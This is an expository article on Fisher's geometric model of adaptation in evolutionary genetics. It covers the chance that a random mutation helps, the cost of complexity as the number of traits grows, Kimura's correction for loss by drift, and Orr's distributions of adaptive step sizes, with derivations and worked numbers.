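# Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity in adaptation

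## The model and the biology it assumes

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald A. Fisher published his geometric model of how organisms adapt to their surroundings in 1930. The model represents an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each of its traits, and a mutation as a step from that point in a random direction. The mutation is an improvement only if it brings the organism closer to the best combination of traits. In 2000 the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr derived from the model that the more traits an organism has to get right at once, the more slowly it adapts. This effect is known as the "cost of complexity".

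*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the code of an AI system that helps to build its successors to the genome of an organism. If the analogy holds, the result would also bear on self-improving machines, and a design with many features to get right might become slower to improve. But in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) contrasts the small, random mutations of biology with the strongly directed changes that an AI could make in designing its descendants.

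### The biological terms

A mutation is a change, sometimes a tiny one, in an organism's DNA. In at least three orders of insects, resistance to one family of insecticides comes from the same substitution in the same gene, which replaces the amino acid alanine with serine. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, gives this as a case of adaptation by a single change of large effect. A trait is a measurable feature on which natural selection acts, such as the side branching of a maize plant. A single gene, *teosinte branched-1*, appears to account for the difference in branching between maize and its wild ancestor.

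Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, define fitness as reproductive success. Evolution depends on fitness relative to the rest of the population, which is measured by the selection coefficient s. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, set the resident type's fitness at 1 and the mutant's at 1 + s. A mutant with s = −0.02 therefore leaves 98 offspring for every 100 that the resident leaves. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, reports that some mutations in a long-running experiment with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* raised fitness by as much as 10 per cent, or s = 0.1.

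A helpful mutation can still be lost by chance, for example if a cow eats the only plant that carries it before the plant sets seed. Random change of this kind in how common a gene variant is is called genetic drift. A mutation reaches fixation when it spreads to every member of the population. Nichol and colleagues note that a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N probability of fixation in a population of constant size N. In a colony of a thousand cells, that is one in a thousand. The probability is higher for helpful mutations and lower for harmful ones.

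The N in such formulas is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals. In a herd of 1,000 cattle where ten bulls sire every calf, half of each new generation's genes come from those ten bulls, and the standard formula for unequal sex ratios gives an effective size of about 40.

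Pleiotropy means that one mutation affects several traits. For example, the mutations that cause phenylketonuria in humans lighten the hair and skin and, if the disease is untreated, impair brain development. Epistasis means that the fitness effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues built every combination of five mutations in an *E. coli* gene for antibiotic resistance. The five mutations can accumulate in 120 different orders, and Nichol and colleagues report that selection could favor every step in only 18 of them. In the other orders, at least one mutation that helps in another genetic background doesn't help in the one where it arises.

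Orr (2005), in *The Genetic Theory of Adaptation*, follows Fisher in using "adaptation" to mean the movement of a population towards the form that best fits its present environment. The geometric model describes adaptation in this sense. Selection can also make a gene more common without moving the population towards that form, as when competition among selfish genes shifts a population's sex ratio.

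### The model

Suppose that only two traits matter to an animal, its body size and the thickness of its coat. If we measure each trait from its best value, the optimum lies where the two axes cross, and the animal is a point on the plane. A circle centered on the optimum and passing through this point joins all the combinations of size and coat thickness that are as fit as the animal. Combinations inside the circle are fitter, and those outside are less fit. A mutation is an arrow of some length that starts at the animal's position and is equally likely to point in any direction. If the tip lands inside the circle, the mutation helps.

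For an organism with n traits the plane becomes an n-dimensional space and the circle a sphere, or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Let z be the distance from the organism to the optimum and r the length of the mutational step. Tenaillon counts three ingredients in the whole model: the number of traits, the rule by which fitness falls with distance, and the way mutations move the organism. Fisher needed only that fitness falls as z grows. Later authors usually take a bell-shaped curve,

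w = exp(−z²/2),

where w is fitness and the optimum has w = 1.

An organism at z = 1 has fitness 0.61. A mutation of size r = 0.5 that points straight at the optimum raises its fitness to 0.88, so s is about +0.45. A mutation of the same size at right angles to that line leaves the organism slightly farther from the optimum, and s is about −0.12. If the first mutation instead occurs in an organism already at the optimum, it changes body size and coat by the same amount but can only lead away from the best combination, so s is again about −0.12. The model therefore produces epistasis without any extra assumption, because mutations have additive effects on traits but their effects on fitness depend on where the organism starts. These values of s are much larger than most real ones, but the geometry is the same for small steps.

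More traits make a random step less useful, and the reason is visible in the sideways mutation just described. A step at right angles to the line towards the optimum still loses ground, because the sphere curves away beneath it. To come out ahead, a step of length r has to include a movement of more than r²/(2z) towards the optimum. With two traits that is a modest demand. With many, a random step divides its length among many directions, only one of which leads to the optimum, and its typical movement along that one direction is r/√n. Dividing the movement required by the movement typically on offer gives the scaled mutation size,

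x = r√n/(2z).

In the example above (r = 0.5, z = 1), increasing the number of traits from two to a hundred raises x from about 0.35 to 2.5 and lowers the chance that the mutation helps from 42 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The size of the mutation and the organism's distance from its optimum are the same in both cases.

The original papers use the letter d in two ways. Fisher's d is the diameter of the sphere, so d = 2z and x = r√n/d. Orr follows Fisher and places the population at a distance d/2 from the optimum. Tenaillon uses d for the distance itself, which we call z, so x = r√n/(2d). Confusing the two definitions makes x wrong by a factor of two.

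The word "trait" also has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the n traits must be independent. The lengths of an animal's left and right legs hardly count as two traits, since almost any mutation that lengthens one lengthens the other. Tenaillon describes the axes as idealised combinations of the features a biologist would measure, and defines phenotypic complexity as the number of such independent traits that an organism exposes to selection in a given environment. Counting anatomical features therefore doesn't give n, and the same organism may have a different n in a different environment.

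### What the model takes for granted

Fisher's version assumes isotropy, meaning that all directions in trait space are alike for both mutation and selection. For mutation, *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* gives the exact condition that the covariance matrix of mutational effects has the form m²I, where I is the identity matrix. Mutational effects then have the same variance m² on every trait and are uncorrelated between traits. For selection, a departure of a given length from the optimum must reduce fitness by the same amount whichever trait it affects. Choosing suitable units for each axis can always make selection isotropic, but it cannot in general make mutation isotropic at the same time. The substantive assumption is therefore that both are isotropic in the same units. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane objected early on that Fisher had oversimplified how selection acts.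 Waxman and Welch (2005), in *Fisher's Microscope and Haldane's Ellipse*, show that letting the strength of selection vary between traits answers the objection.

Universal pleiotropy, the assumption that every mutation affects every trait, follows from isotropic mutation but is weaker, because a mutation could affect all traits and still change some much more than others. It looks like the least biologically realistic of the assumptions, and it is hard to test. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* repeats the criticism that no data could refute it, because nobody can measure everything a mutation does. Experimenters can, however, count how many of the traits they measured changed.

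Comparing simple organisms with complex ones requires a related choice about what to hold fixed as the number of traits, n, increases. Orr's result concerns mutations of a given total size r. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* instead holds fixed the typical effect on each trait, so the total size of a mutation grows in proportion to √n. These conventions describe different biology, and a statement about the effect of adding traits means little unless its author specifies which one applies.

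The model also assumes a single, fixed optimum. Real environments change, and several authors have let the optimum move. It is harder to judge whether there is only one. Nichol and colleagues cite measurements of resistance mutations under 15 drug treatments, in which all but one of the resulting maps from genotype to fitness had several peaks. A model with one optimum can still produce such maps, because the peaks are in the space of genotypes and the optimum is in the space of traits. Take an organism at z = 1 and two mutations, each of which moves it by 1 towards the optimum. Either mutation alone puts it at the optimum, and both together overshoot to a distance of 1 on the far side. The four possible genotypes therefore include two peaks. Tenaillon makes the general point that small experimental maps of this kind can come out of Fisher's model and are weak evidence about the larger landscape.

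Finally, most work on the model assumes that mutations are so rare that each one fixes or disappears before the next arrives. The population is then genetically uniform almost all the time, so a single point can represent it, and that point jumps whenever a mutation fixes. Biologists call this sequence of jumps an adaptive walk. Nichol and colleagues give the condition as Nu ≪ 1/log(Ns/2), where u is the mutation rate. For a million cells and s = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.1, so the entire population must produce far fewer than one relevant mutation every ten generations. Large cultures of bacteria, many viruses and many tumours violate this condition. *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* drops the assumption and simulates many mutations competing at once.

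Trait space is continuous in the model, whereas DNA changes in discrete units, but this difference seems to matter less than it might. Tenaillon and colleagues evolved 114 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2 °C and found that selection could favour up to hundreds of alternative mutations in a single gene, with slightly different effects. With so many mutations available, a continuous range is a fair approximation. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating an organism with a finite genome and two traits. The organism's mutations become approximately isotropic once the genome is large, at least in the parts of trait space that many genotypes occupy. The optimum is an exception because only one genotype encodes it.

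### From 1930 to the present

Fisher set out the model in a few pages of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Some early geneticists had thought that evolution proceeds by large jumps, in which a single mutation remakes an organism. Fisher used the model's geometry to argue instead for micromutationism, the view that adaptation proceeds almost entirely by mutations of very small effect. The founders of the modern synthesis, who joined Darwin's theory to genetics in the following decades, cited the argument repeatedly, Orr writes, but hardly anyone developed the model further.

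Its success may have been part of the reason. Tenaillon suggests that geneticists concluded from Fisher's work that helpful mutations are nearly all too small for any experiment to have the power to study them one by one. They worked instead with averages over many genes of small effect. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had left out the loss of new mutations by drift, a correction that favours larger steps. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers began to trace differences in traits to particular stretches of DNA, and kept finding some with large effects.

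Orr returned to the model in 1998 and followed a population all the way to the optimum instead of looking at one mutation at a time. His employer, the University of Rochester, called the work the first new theory of its subject since 1930 in a press release, which understates Kimura's contribution. In 1999 Christina Burch and Lin Chao used the model to interpret the recovery of a virus that carried a harmful mutation. Microbes suited the model well because an experimenter can start a population from a single cell, so any adaptation has to come from new mutations, which are what Fisher's arrows represent.

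Researchers have since applied the model to questions well outside Fisher's. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, for instance, uses a trait space of this kind to interpret large genetic surveys of people. Medical researchers have taken up the model more slowly. Parks and colleagues would like it to be used to predict how tumours evolve under treatment, but they found that most applications to data still concern bacteria.

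## Why small random changes are more likely to help

In his 1930 book, Fisher considered an organism adapted to a situation only to the extent that one can imagine slightly different organisms that would fit the situation less well, or slightly different situations that the organism would fit less well. He thought the usual examples of adaptation were misleading because they match one trait to one feature of the surroundings, as when a giraffe's long neck suits it to browsing on high branches. The more particulars in which organism and situation have to agree, the more clearly the match is an adaptation. Fisher used the geometric model to reason about agreement in many particulars at once.

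Fisher began with three traits because a reader can picture them. A very small change has almost an even chance of ending inside the sphere of fitter forms, since the surface is nearly flat at that scale and half of all directions lead inwards. As the length r of the change grows, the chance falls, reaching zero when r equals the sphere's diameter. Fisher added that real cases involve more than three traits, since even a single organ such as the vertebrate eye has to be right in many more respects. With more traits, the chance still starts at one half and ends at zero, but it falls much faster in between.

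The same reasoning applies to environmental change, because moving the optimum by a random step changes its distance from the organism just as moving the organism does. Fisher inferred that slow changes in climate, which have no tendency to suit any particular species, harm more species than they help. Selection must therefore continually restore lost adaptation.

### The microscope

Fisher compared the organism to a microscope that someone has adjusted to give a clear image, but that still has a small error. Suppose someone now shifts or twists each lens, or alters its curvature, polish or refractive index. A large change of this kind will almost certainly blur the image. But if the change is much smaller than any the maker or user would make on purpose, Fisher wrote, the chance of an improvement should be almost exactly half.

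It matters that many parts move at once. Suppose instead that only the focusing knob turns, by a fixed amount, and a coin toss decides the direction. This is the model with n = 1. Any turn smaller than twice the error has a one-half chance of sharpening the image, and any larger turn makes the image worse in either direction. When every lens moves, most of the disturbance is sideways, meaning that it creates new errors instead of correcting the existing one. The harm from these sideways movements grows with the square of the disturbance, whereas the benefit from any movement in the right direction grows only in proportion to it. A very small disturbance therefore has almost a one-half chance of improving the image, and the chance falls as the disturbance gets larger.

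Fisher thought that the genetics of his day supported this view. By 1930, geneticists knew of a considerable number of large mutations, and he believed that all of them were either definitely pathological or very probably harmful in the wild. This support is fairly weak because geneticists had few small mutations to compare them with, since large ones are, as Fisher noted, the easiest to detect.

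### Deriving the chance of improvement

Let θ be the angle between the mutational step and the straight line from the organism to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the squared distance to the optimum after the step is

z² + r² − 2zr cos θ.

The step helps if this is less than z², which simplifies to

cos θ > r/(2z).

Here cos θ is the movement towards the optimum as a fraction of the step's length. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) interprets the condition as requiring the relative beneficial effect of a mutation to exceed the ratio of its total effect to twice the organism's distance from the optimum. With z = 1 and r = 0.1, the movement towards the optimum must be more than 5 per cent of the step's length. The number of traits doesn't appear in the condition and matters only because it determines how often a random direction meets it.

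In three dimensions the answer follows from a theorem of Archimedes. If parallel planes cut a sphere into slices of equal thickness, every slice has the same area of outer surface. Draw a sphere of radius r around the organism, so that its surface contains all the points where the mutation could end, and slice it at right angles to the line towards the optimum. Slices of equal thickness are equally likely to contain the end point, so cos θ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The fraction of that range above r/(2z) is

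P = ½(1 − r/(2z)).

This is Fisher's formula, and it is exact for every r up to the diameter 2z. With z = 1 and r = 0.1, it gives 0.475.

*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a university reading group, gives ½(1 − 3r/(8z)) instead and says that this differs slightly from Fisher's result, which is correct. The calculation in the notes finds what fraction of the volume of a ball of radius r around the organism lies in the fitter region, but a mutation of size r always ends on the ball's surface. Using the volume averages over steps of every length up to r. The mean length of those steps is 3r/4, which explains the extra factor of 3/4. For a step as long as the diameter of the fitter region, the formula in the notes gives a one-in-eight chance of improvement, although no step of that length can help.

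An exact expression also exists for any number of traits from two upwards. In the supporting information to a paper on organisms with two copies of each gene, Sellis and colleagues give it as a ratio of two integrals:

P = ∫₀ᵃ sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ, where a = arccos(r/(2z)).

The directions at an angle φ from the line to the optimum form a ring, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, whose size is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²φ. Setting n = 3 gives Fisher's formula, and n = 2 gives a/π. When n is large, almost all directions are close to 90 degrees, so a random step is almost always nearly perpendicular to the line to the optimum. With 100 traits, the ring at 80 degrees is about 22 per cent as large as the one at 90 degrees. With 1,000 traits, it is less than a millionth as large.

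With many traits there is a simpler route. One way to choose a random direction is to draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and use them as the coordinates of an arrow. The arrow favours no direction, because the joint distribution of the numbers looks the same from every angle. Its length is close to √n, since the squares of the coordinates average about 1. If the first axis points at the optimum, cos θ is the first coordinate divided by the length of the arrow, so √n·cos θ is close to the first coordinate itself, which is a standard normal variable. Multiplying both sides of the condition for improvement by √n then gives

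√n·cos θ > r√n/(2z) = x,

and the chance of meeting it is

P ≈ 1 − Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. This is why the scaled mutation size x fixes the chance that a mutation helps. Fisher plotted the curve but left out the derivation, which Tenaillon credits Daniel Hartl and Clifford Taubes with making much more explicit in 1996.

Simulations of random directions in the 2021 notes confirm that the approximation is good from about ten traits upwards. Sellis and colleagues warn that it deviates significantly when there are few traits, which mattered for their own two-trait simulations. For a step as long as the distance to the optimum (r = z), the exact chance with two traits is 0.33 and the approximation gives 0.24. With ten traits, the values are 0.059 and 0.057.

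For an organism at z = 1 and a mutation of size r = 0.1, x is 0.16 with 10 traits, and the chance that the mutation helps is about 0.44. With 100 traits, x is 0.5 and the chance is 0.31. With 1,000 traits, x is 1.58 and the chance is 0.06. The mutation would have to shrink to r = 0.01 to bring the chance back to 0.44 with 1,000 traits. A hundredfold increase in the number of traits therefore requires a tenfold reduction in mutation size to keep the same chance of improvement.

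Moving closer to the optimum has a similar effect. With 100 traits, the chance that a mutation of size 0.1 helps falls from 0.31 at z = 1 to 0.16 at z = 0.5 and 0.02 at z = 0.25. Tenaillon cites experiments on a virus that infects bacteria, in which up to 20 per cent of mutations were helpful in very unfit strains, while the experimenters detected no helpful mutations in fit ones. Fisher's model predicts that helpful mutations are rarer in fitter strains, but so do most models in which fitness has a ceiling.

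The formulas assume that surfaces of equal fitness are spheres. If selection is stronger on some traits than on others, as in Waxman and Welch's answer to Haldane, these surfaces have another shape and the condition cos θ > r/(2z) no longer holds exactly. The probability that a very small mutation is beneficial still approaches one half, as long as the surface is smooth, the starting point is not the optimum, and mutations in opposite directions are equally likely.

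### Fisher's standard size

Fisher compared the size of a mutation with what he called a standard magnitude, d/√n, or 2z/√n in the notation used here. x is the mutation's size divided by this standard. For an organism at z = 1 with 100 traits, the standard is 0.2, and a mutation of exactly that size helps a little less than one time in six. Because the standard shrinks as the organism approaches its optimum, Fisher treated it as an inverse measure of how well adapted the organism is.

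He then imagined two opposing kinds of selection acting on the same supply of random changes, one accumulating every change that improves adaptation and the other every change that impairs it. For very small changes, they would be equally effective. Fisher wrote that the destructive kind is already 28 per cent more effective at a tenth of the standard size, and 13 times as effective at the standard size.

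Fisher printed these figures without the calculation behind them. It is tempting to read them as counts of harmful mutations for each helpful one, but at the standard size that count is only 5.3. The figures also take into account how far each mutation moves the organism. When r is small compared with z and n is large, a mutation brings the organism closer to the optimum by about

r cos θ − r²/(2z) = (r/√n)(y − x),

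where y = √n·cos θ is the standard normal variable from the derivation above. A negative value means that the organism moves away. Measured in units of r/√n, the expected gain per mutation from the helpful ones alone is

G(x) = φ(x) − x[1 − Φ(x)],

where φ(x) is now the height of the standard normal curve at x. Since y averages zero, the average over all mutations is a loss of x. The harmful mutations must therefore contribute an expected loss of G(x) + x, and the ratio of expected loss to expected gain is 1 + x/G(x). This reproduces Fisher's figures almost to the digit:

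| Size relative to the standard (x) | Chance of helping | Harmful mutations per helpful one | Expected loss ÷ expected gain | Fisher's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 28 per cent more |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 2.24 | 3.53 | over 3½ |
| 1 | 0.16 | 5.30 | 13.0 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 43 | 236.5 | 236 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 740 | 7,851 | 7,852 |

Total harm exceeds total benefit by a larger ratio than harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones, because most helpful mutations of this size help only slightly. At the standard size, the average harmful mutation moves the organism about two and a half times as far from the optimum as the average helpful one moves it closer. The resulting ratio of 13 to 1 describes the effect of undirected mutation without selection. It doesn't mean that a population loses ground 13 times as fast as it gains it, because selection tends to remove harmful mutations.

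### From the chance of helping to the size of evolutionary steps

In Fisher's model, a random change is less likely to help if it is larger, if the organism has more traits to get right, or if the organism is already close to its optimum. Micromutationism, the view that only the tiniest genetic changes contribute to adaptation, is a different claim, although Orr attributes it to Fisher. As late as 1998, the University of Rochester described it as standard theory.

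Fisher was more guarded in print than this suggests. In his chapter's summary, he states only how the chance of improvement depends on the size of the change and the closeness of the fit. In the next chapter, though, he says he believes evolutionary steps are ordinarily smaller than the mutations geneticists could then study. He was discussing why nobody had found an old gene, superseded by a better one of visible effect, that survived in the population as a rare recessive (a gene whose effect shows only in individuals that inherit two copies). Perhaps evolution doesn't usually take such large steps, or perhaps new genes are rarely fully dominant over the ones they replace. Fisher believed both explanations and concluded that the observation couldn't prove either of them.

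Inferring micromutationism from the geometry requires knowing how much each helpful mutation achieves. For an organism at z = 1 with 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.01 helps 48 per cent of the time and one of size 0.1 helps 31 per cent of the time. If selection could discard every harmful mutation and keep every helpful one, the smaller mutations would advance the organism by about 0.0004 each on average, and the larger ones by about 0.002, five times as much. As mutation size approaches zero, the chance of helping approaches its maximum, but the average advance approaches zero. Some helpful mutations are also lost to drift, as Kimura pointed out, and these losses shift the balance further towards larger steps.

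The share of helpful mutations that are small also depends on how often mutations of each size arise. In the same organism, a mutation of size 0.1 is about 50 times as likely to help as one of size 0.5, but if the larger mutations arose a hundred times as often, most of the helpful mutations would be large. Orr considers it almost certain that small mutations are more common, which favours Fisher's followers, but this is a fact about how genes mutate and does not follow from the geometry. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* makes a related distinction when it says that Fisher's argument concerns the likelihood of gradualism, which is how probable gradualism makes the evidence, and not the probability of gradualism itself. One can know that small mutations make improvement more probable without knowing how probable it is that a particular improvement came from a small mutation.

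Maxwell and Sober (2023), in *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation*, examine whether any argument of this form could work. They note that gradualism, the randomness of mutation and the power of natural selection are pairwise logically independent, so neither of the other two claims implies gradualism by itself. They credit Fisher with an important start towards combining the claims by showing that random mutations with smaller effects on two or more traits have higher fitness on average.

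With the bell-shaped fitness curve, a random mutation of size r changes the logarithm of fitness by −r²/2 on average, whatever the number of traits and the distance to the optimum. Fitness falls by about half a per cent for r = 0.1 and about 12 per cent for r = 0.5. The average is a poor guide to adaptation, though, because it includes the harmful mutations that selection will remove. Maxwell and Sober conclude from Kimura's work on fixation that Fisher's argument for gradualism was mistaken. Orr and Jerry Coyne had been less critical in 1992, calling the theory behind micromutationism inconclusive but allowing that the view might still be correct.

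Fisher's conclusion has held up better as a comparison between simple and complex adaptations. CSHL Press's *The Interaction between Selection and Other Forces*, the notes to a textbook chapter, states that the risk of chance loss raises the typical size of the mutations that contribute to adaptation, but that those behind complex adaptations should still tend to be smaller than those behind simpler ones. The standard size 2z/√n supports this, since an organism with four times as many traits needs mutations half as large for the same chance of improvement. These smaller mutations need not be tiny, however. With 25 traits, a mutation whose size is a fifth of the distance to the optimum still has a 31 per cent chance of helping.

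## Loss of new mutations by chance and the sizes of adaptive steps

A new mutation starts as a single copy, and a small advantage does little to protect it from being lost by chance. In an asexual population of constant size, each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average. If the actual number varies randomly around that average, following a Poisson distribution, about 37 per cent of individuals leave none. A mutant with s = 0.01 leaves 1.01 offspring on average, and its chance of leaving none is still 36 per cent. Within ten generations, its line has died out in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for a mutation that has no effect on fitness.

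Kimura (1962) credits Fisher with the first quantitative treatment of this problem, in 1922, and adds that Fisher worked out a mutant gene's chance of ultimate survival in 1930. Fisher published the geometric model that same year but didn't combine the two results.

### The chance of fixation

Let π be the probability that a mutant's line of descent survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if the lines of all the mutant's offspring die out. With a Poisson number of offspring averaging 1 + s, this means that

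1 − π = exp(−(1 + s)π).

When s is small, π is small too, and expanding the exponential gives π ≈ 2s, an approximation Haldane published in 1927. A mutation with s = 0.01 therefore survives about one time in fifty (the full equation gives 0.0197). Once there are a few hundred copies of such a mutation, it is very unlikely to be lost by chance, so in a large population a mutation that survives the early generations will almost certainly reach fixation.

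The approximation fails for both very large and very small advantages. At s = 0.1 it gives a fixation probability of 0.2, while the equation gives 0.18. At s = 0.5 it gives 1, while the true probability is 0.58. In *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation I*, Kopp and Hermisson (2009) use the more accurate 1 − exp(−2s), which gives 0.63 at s = 0.5. Advantages of this size do occur. In *The Distribution of Beneficial Mutant Effects Under Strong Selection*, Barrett, M'Gonigle and Otto (2006) point out that the theory assumed small selection coefficients, but some experiments, especially those in novel environments, have found strong selection.

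For very small advantages, population size matters. Kimura's general formula, applied to one new copy among N asexual individuals, is

π = (1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns)).

In a population of 1,000, a mutation with s = 0.0001 has a fixation probability of 0.0011, barely higher than the 0.001 of a mutation with no effect. The rule that a beneficial mutation fixes with probability 2s applies only when s is well above 1/N.

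The same rule determines which of several available mutations fixes first. Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, uses a result by John Gillespie for populations in which mutations are rare. If all the helpful mutations arise equally often, the chance that a particular one fixes next is its selection coefficient divided by the sum of all their selection coefficients. If two mutations are available, with s = 0.03 and s = 0.01, the one with s = 0.03 fixes next three times out of four. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) applies this weighting to Fisher's model.

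### Kimura's correction

Fisher's curve shows how often mutations of each size help. In his 1983 book, Kimura multiplied this by the chance that a helpful mutation escapes loss. If a mutation's advantage grows in proportion to its size, so does its chance of fixation, and the contribution of mutations of scaled size x to adaptation is proportional to

x[1 − Φ(x)].

Near x = 0, almost half of all mutations are beneficial, but hardly any of these survive. As x increases, beneficial mutations become rarer but more likely to survive. The probability that a mutation is beneficial and survives is greatest where 1 − Φ(x) = xφ(x), at x ≈ 0.75, and 23 per cent of mutations of this size are beneficial.

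This curve agrees with later descriptions of Kimura's version. Orr writes that Kimura assumed that mutations of all sizes are equally common and concluded that adaptation typically involves mutations of intermediate size. Kopp and Hermisson (2009), in *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation II*, describe Kimura's argument as a sieve that passes mutations in proportion to their size.

The proportionality is only approximate because a larger mutation also makes a larger sideways movement, which cancels part of its advantage. With the bell-shaped fitness curve, the selection coefficient of a small step is about (zr/√n)(y − x), where y is again the standard normal variable for the step's direction. Averaging the chance of fixation over all directions gives a quantity proportional to xG(x), where G(x) is the expected gain from the previous section. This quantity peaks at x ≈ 0.61 instead of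 0.75. For an organism at z = 1 with 100 traits, these peaks correspond to mutation sizes of 0.12 and 0.15.

| Mutation size (r) | Scaled size (x) | Chance of helping | Average s when it helps | Number fixed per 10,000 that arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.0008 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0036 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.0064 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.011 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 2 |

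A mutation of size 0.01 is less than a fifth as likely to become fixed as one of size 0.1, so the smaller mutations would have to arise more than five times as often to contribute as many fixed mutations. Kimura's correction refutes the inference from Fisher's curve to micromutationism, but it doesn't show that most fixed mutations are of intermediate size, because smaller mutations may well arise that often.

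The favoured size is still a fixed fraction of Fisher's standard size. At z = 1, the favoured size falls from 0.12 with 100 traits to 0.012 with 10,000.

### From one step to a whole walk

Kimura's curve describes a single substitution at a given distance from the optimum. Geneticists who compare two populations or species usually see the result of many substitutions, each of which occurred at a different distance. In 1998 Orr worked out the distribution of substitution sizes over the entire adaptive walk.

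After a helpful mutation fixes, the population is closer to the optimum and the sphere of fitter forms shrinks. Fisher's standard size shrinks in the same proportion. If mutations of all sizes are equally common, the population's new situation is the same as the old one on a smaller scale. The next step is therefore smaller on average, but it removes the same average fraction of the remaining distance.

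When mutations of all sizes are equally common, the xG(x) calculation implies that each substitution removes about 1.6/n of the remaining distance to the optimum, where n is the number of traits. With 25 traits, that is about 6 per cent per substitution, so a population needs around 35 substitutions to cover 90 per cent of the original distance. Orr describes the average sizes of successive steps as an approximately geometric sequence, in which each term is a nearly constant fraction of the one before.

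The sizes fixed at any one distance have a humped distribution, with few very small steps and few very large ones. The hump moves towards zero as the population approaches the optimum, and adding the distributions together over the whole walk gives one that falls steadily over most of its range. In the example with 25 traits, starting at z = 1 and stopping after 90 per cent of the distance, steps of size 0.4 are 3.8 times as rare as steps of 0.2, steps of 0.6 are 3.7 times as rare as steps of 0.4, and steps of 0.8 are 4.2 times as rare as steps of 0.6. In an exact exponential distribution, these three ratios would be equal. Steps below about 0.04 depart from the exponential pattern and become rarer again, because drift eliminates most small mutations and the walk stops before the population needs very fine adjustments.

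An exponential distribution contains many small steps and a few large ones, and the largest fifth account for about half of the total length. Orr also found that the largest step of a walk is on average far larger than Fisher's argument implied. Most of the large steps come early, because the population is then farthest from the optimum.

*The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* reports an experiment that found the same order, with the largest gains in fitness coming first and each later mutation adding less. An exponential decline fitted the data modestly better than a straight line, but the experimenters observed only three steps and could not reject either.

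### Other distributions of mutations

Except in the case where all sizes are equally common, Orr's 1998 calculation assumed that mutations become smaller as the population approaches its optimum. This makes each stage an exact scaled-down copy of the last, but it is biologically doubtful because the copying errors that produce mutations have no obvious connection with how far an organism is from its optimum.

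Orr therefore ran simulations in 1999 in which the distribution of mutation sizes stayed the same throughout the walk. The simulated organisms had 25 traits and started at a distance of 1 from the optimum. In one set, new mutations had exponentially distributed sizes with a mean of 0.1. Orr examined the fixed mutations after populations had covered 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the distance, sampling more than 12,000 substitutions at each stage from 200 to 500 walks. The sizes of the fixed mutations were nearly exponentially distributed at all three stages. The same was true in samples of more than 16,000 substitutions when new mutations followed a gamma distribution with the same mean but a greater concentration near zero.

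The sizes of adaptive steps are exponentially distributed even when small mutations are no more common than large ones, so the pattern does not require an exponential supply of mutations. Orr simulated this case, again with 25 traits, over 50,000 substitutions. The pattern appears because a uniform distribution has no characteristic size, so halving all distances leaves its shape unchanged. Other power laws share this property, and Orr also obtained exponential results with mutation frequencies proportional to r⁻², r⁻¹ and r^(−1/2).

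For distributions that do have a characteristic size, Orr found two conditions for the exponential pattern. Small mutations must be more common than large ones, and the average mutation must be small compared with the starting distance to the optimum. The population must also have covered a reasonably large part of that distance, though the exact fraction matters little. Orr considers both conditions realistic because geneticists usually choose to study populations or species that differ greatly. For example, two species of monkeyflower differed by more than seven standard deviations in 8 of the 12 floral traits measured. This is a reason to expect the pattern in published studies, but it doesn't show whether the pattern holds when the environment changes only slightly.

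Experimenters usually measure a mutation's effects on single traits instead of its total size r. Orr showed that the average absolute effect on a single trait is √(2/π) × r/√n, which is about 0.16r with 25 traits. In simulations of 1,000 walks, with more than 32,000 substitutions, the effects on a single trait showed a strong, though not perfect, exponential trend. This held whether all traits started equally far from their best values or some started much farther away than others. Orr doubted that genetic analysis could distinguish this distribution from an exact exponential.

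### How much fitness each step adds

So far, size has meant distance in trait space. A convenient starting point for measuring size in fitness is the log-fitness deficit s₀ = −ln w, which equals z²/2 when fitness follows the bell-shaped curve. For example, an organism with a fitness of 0.905 has a deficit of 0.1.

Tenaillon reports results by Guillaume Martin and Thomas Lenormand for a population with a small deficit and many traits, in which each mutation adds an independent, normally distributed change to every trait. If typical mutations are large enough to scatter far beyond the sphere of fitter forms, the rare ones that land inside it are spread almost evenly through its volume. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's volume lies close to its surface. With 100 traits, 63 per cent of it is in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. Most of the helpful mutations therefore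 land just inside the surface and remove only a small part of the deficit.

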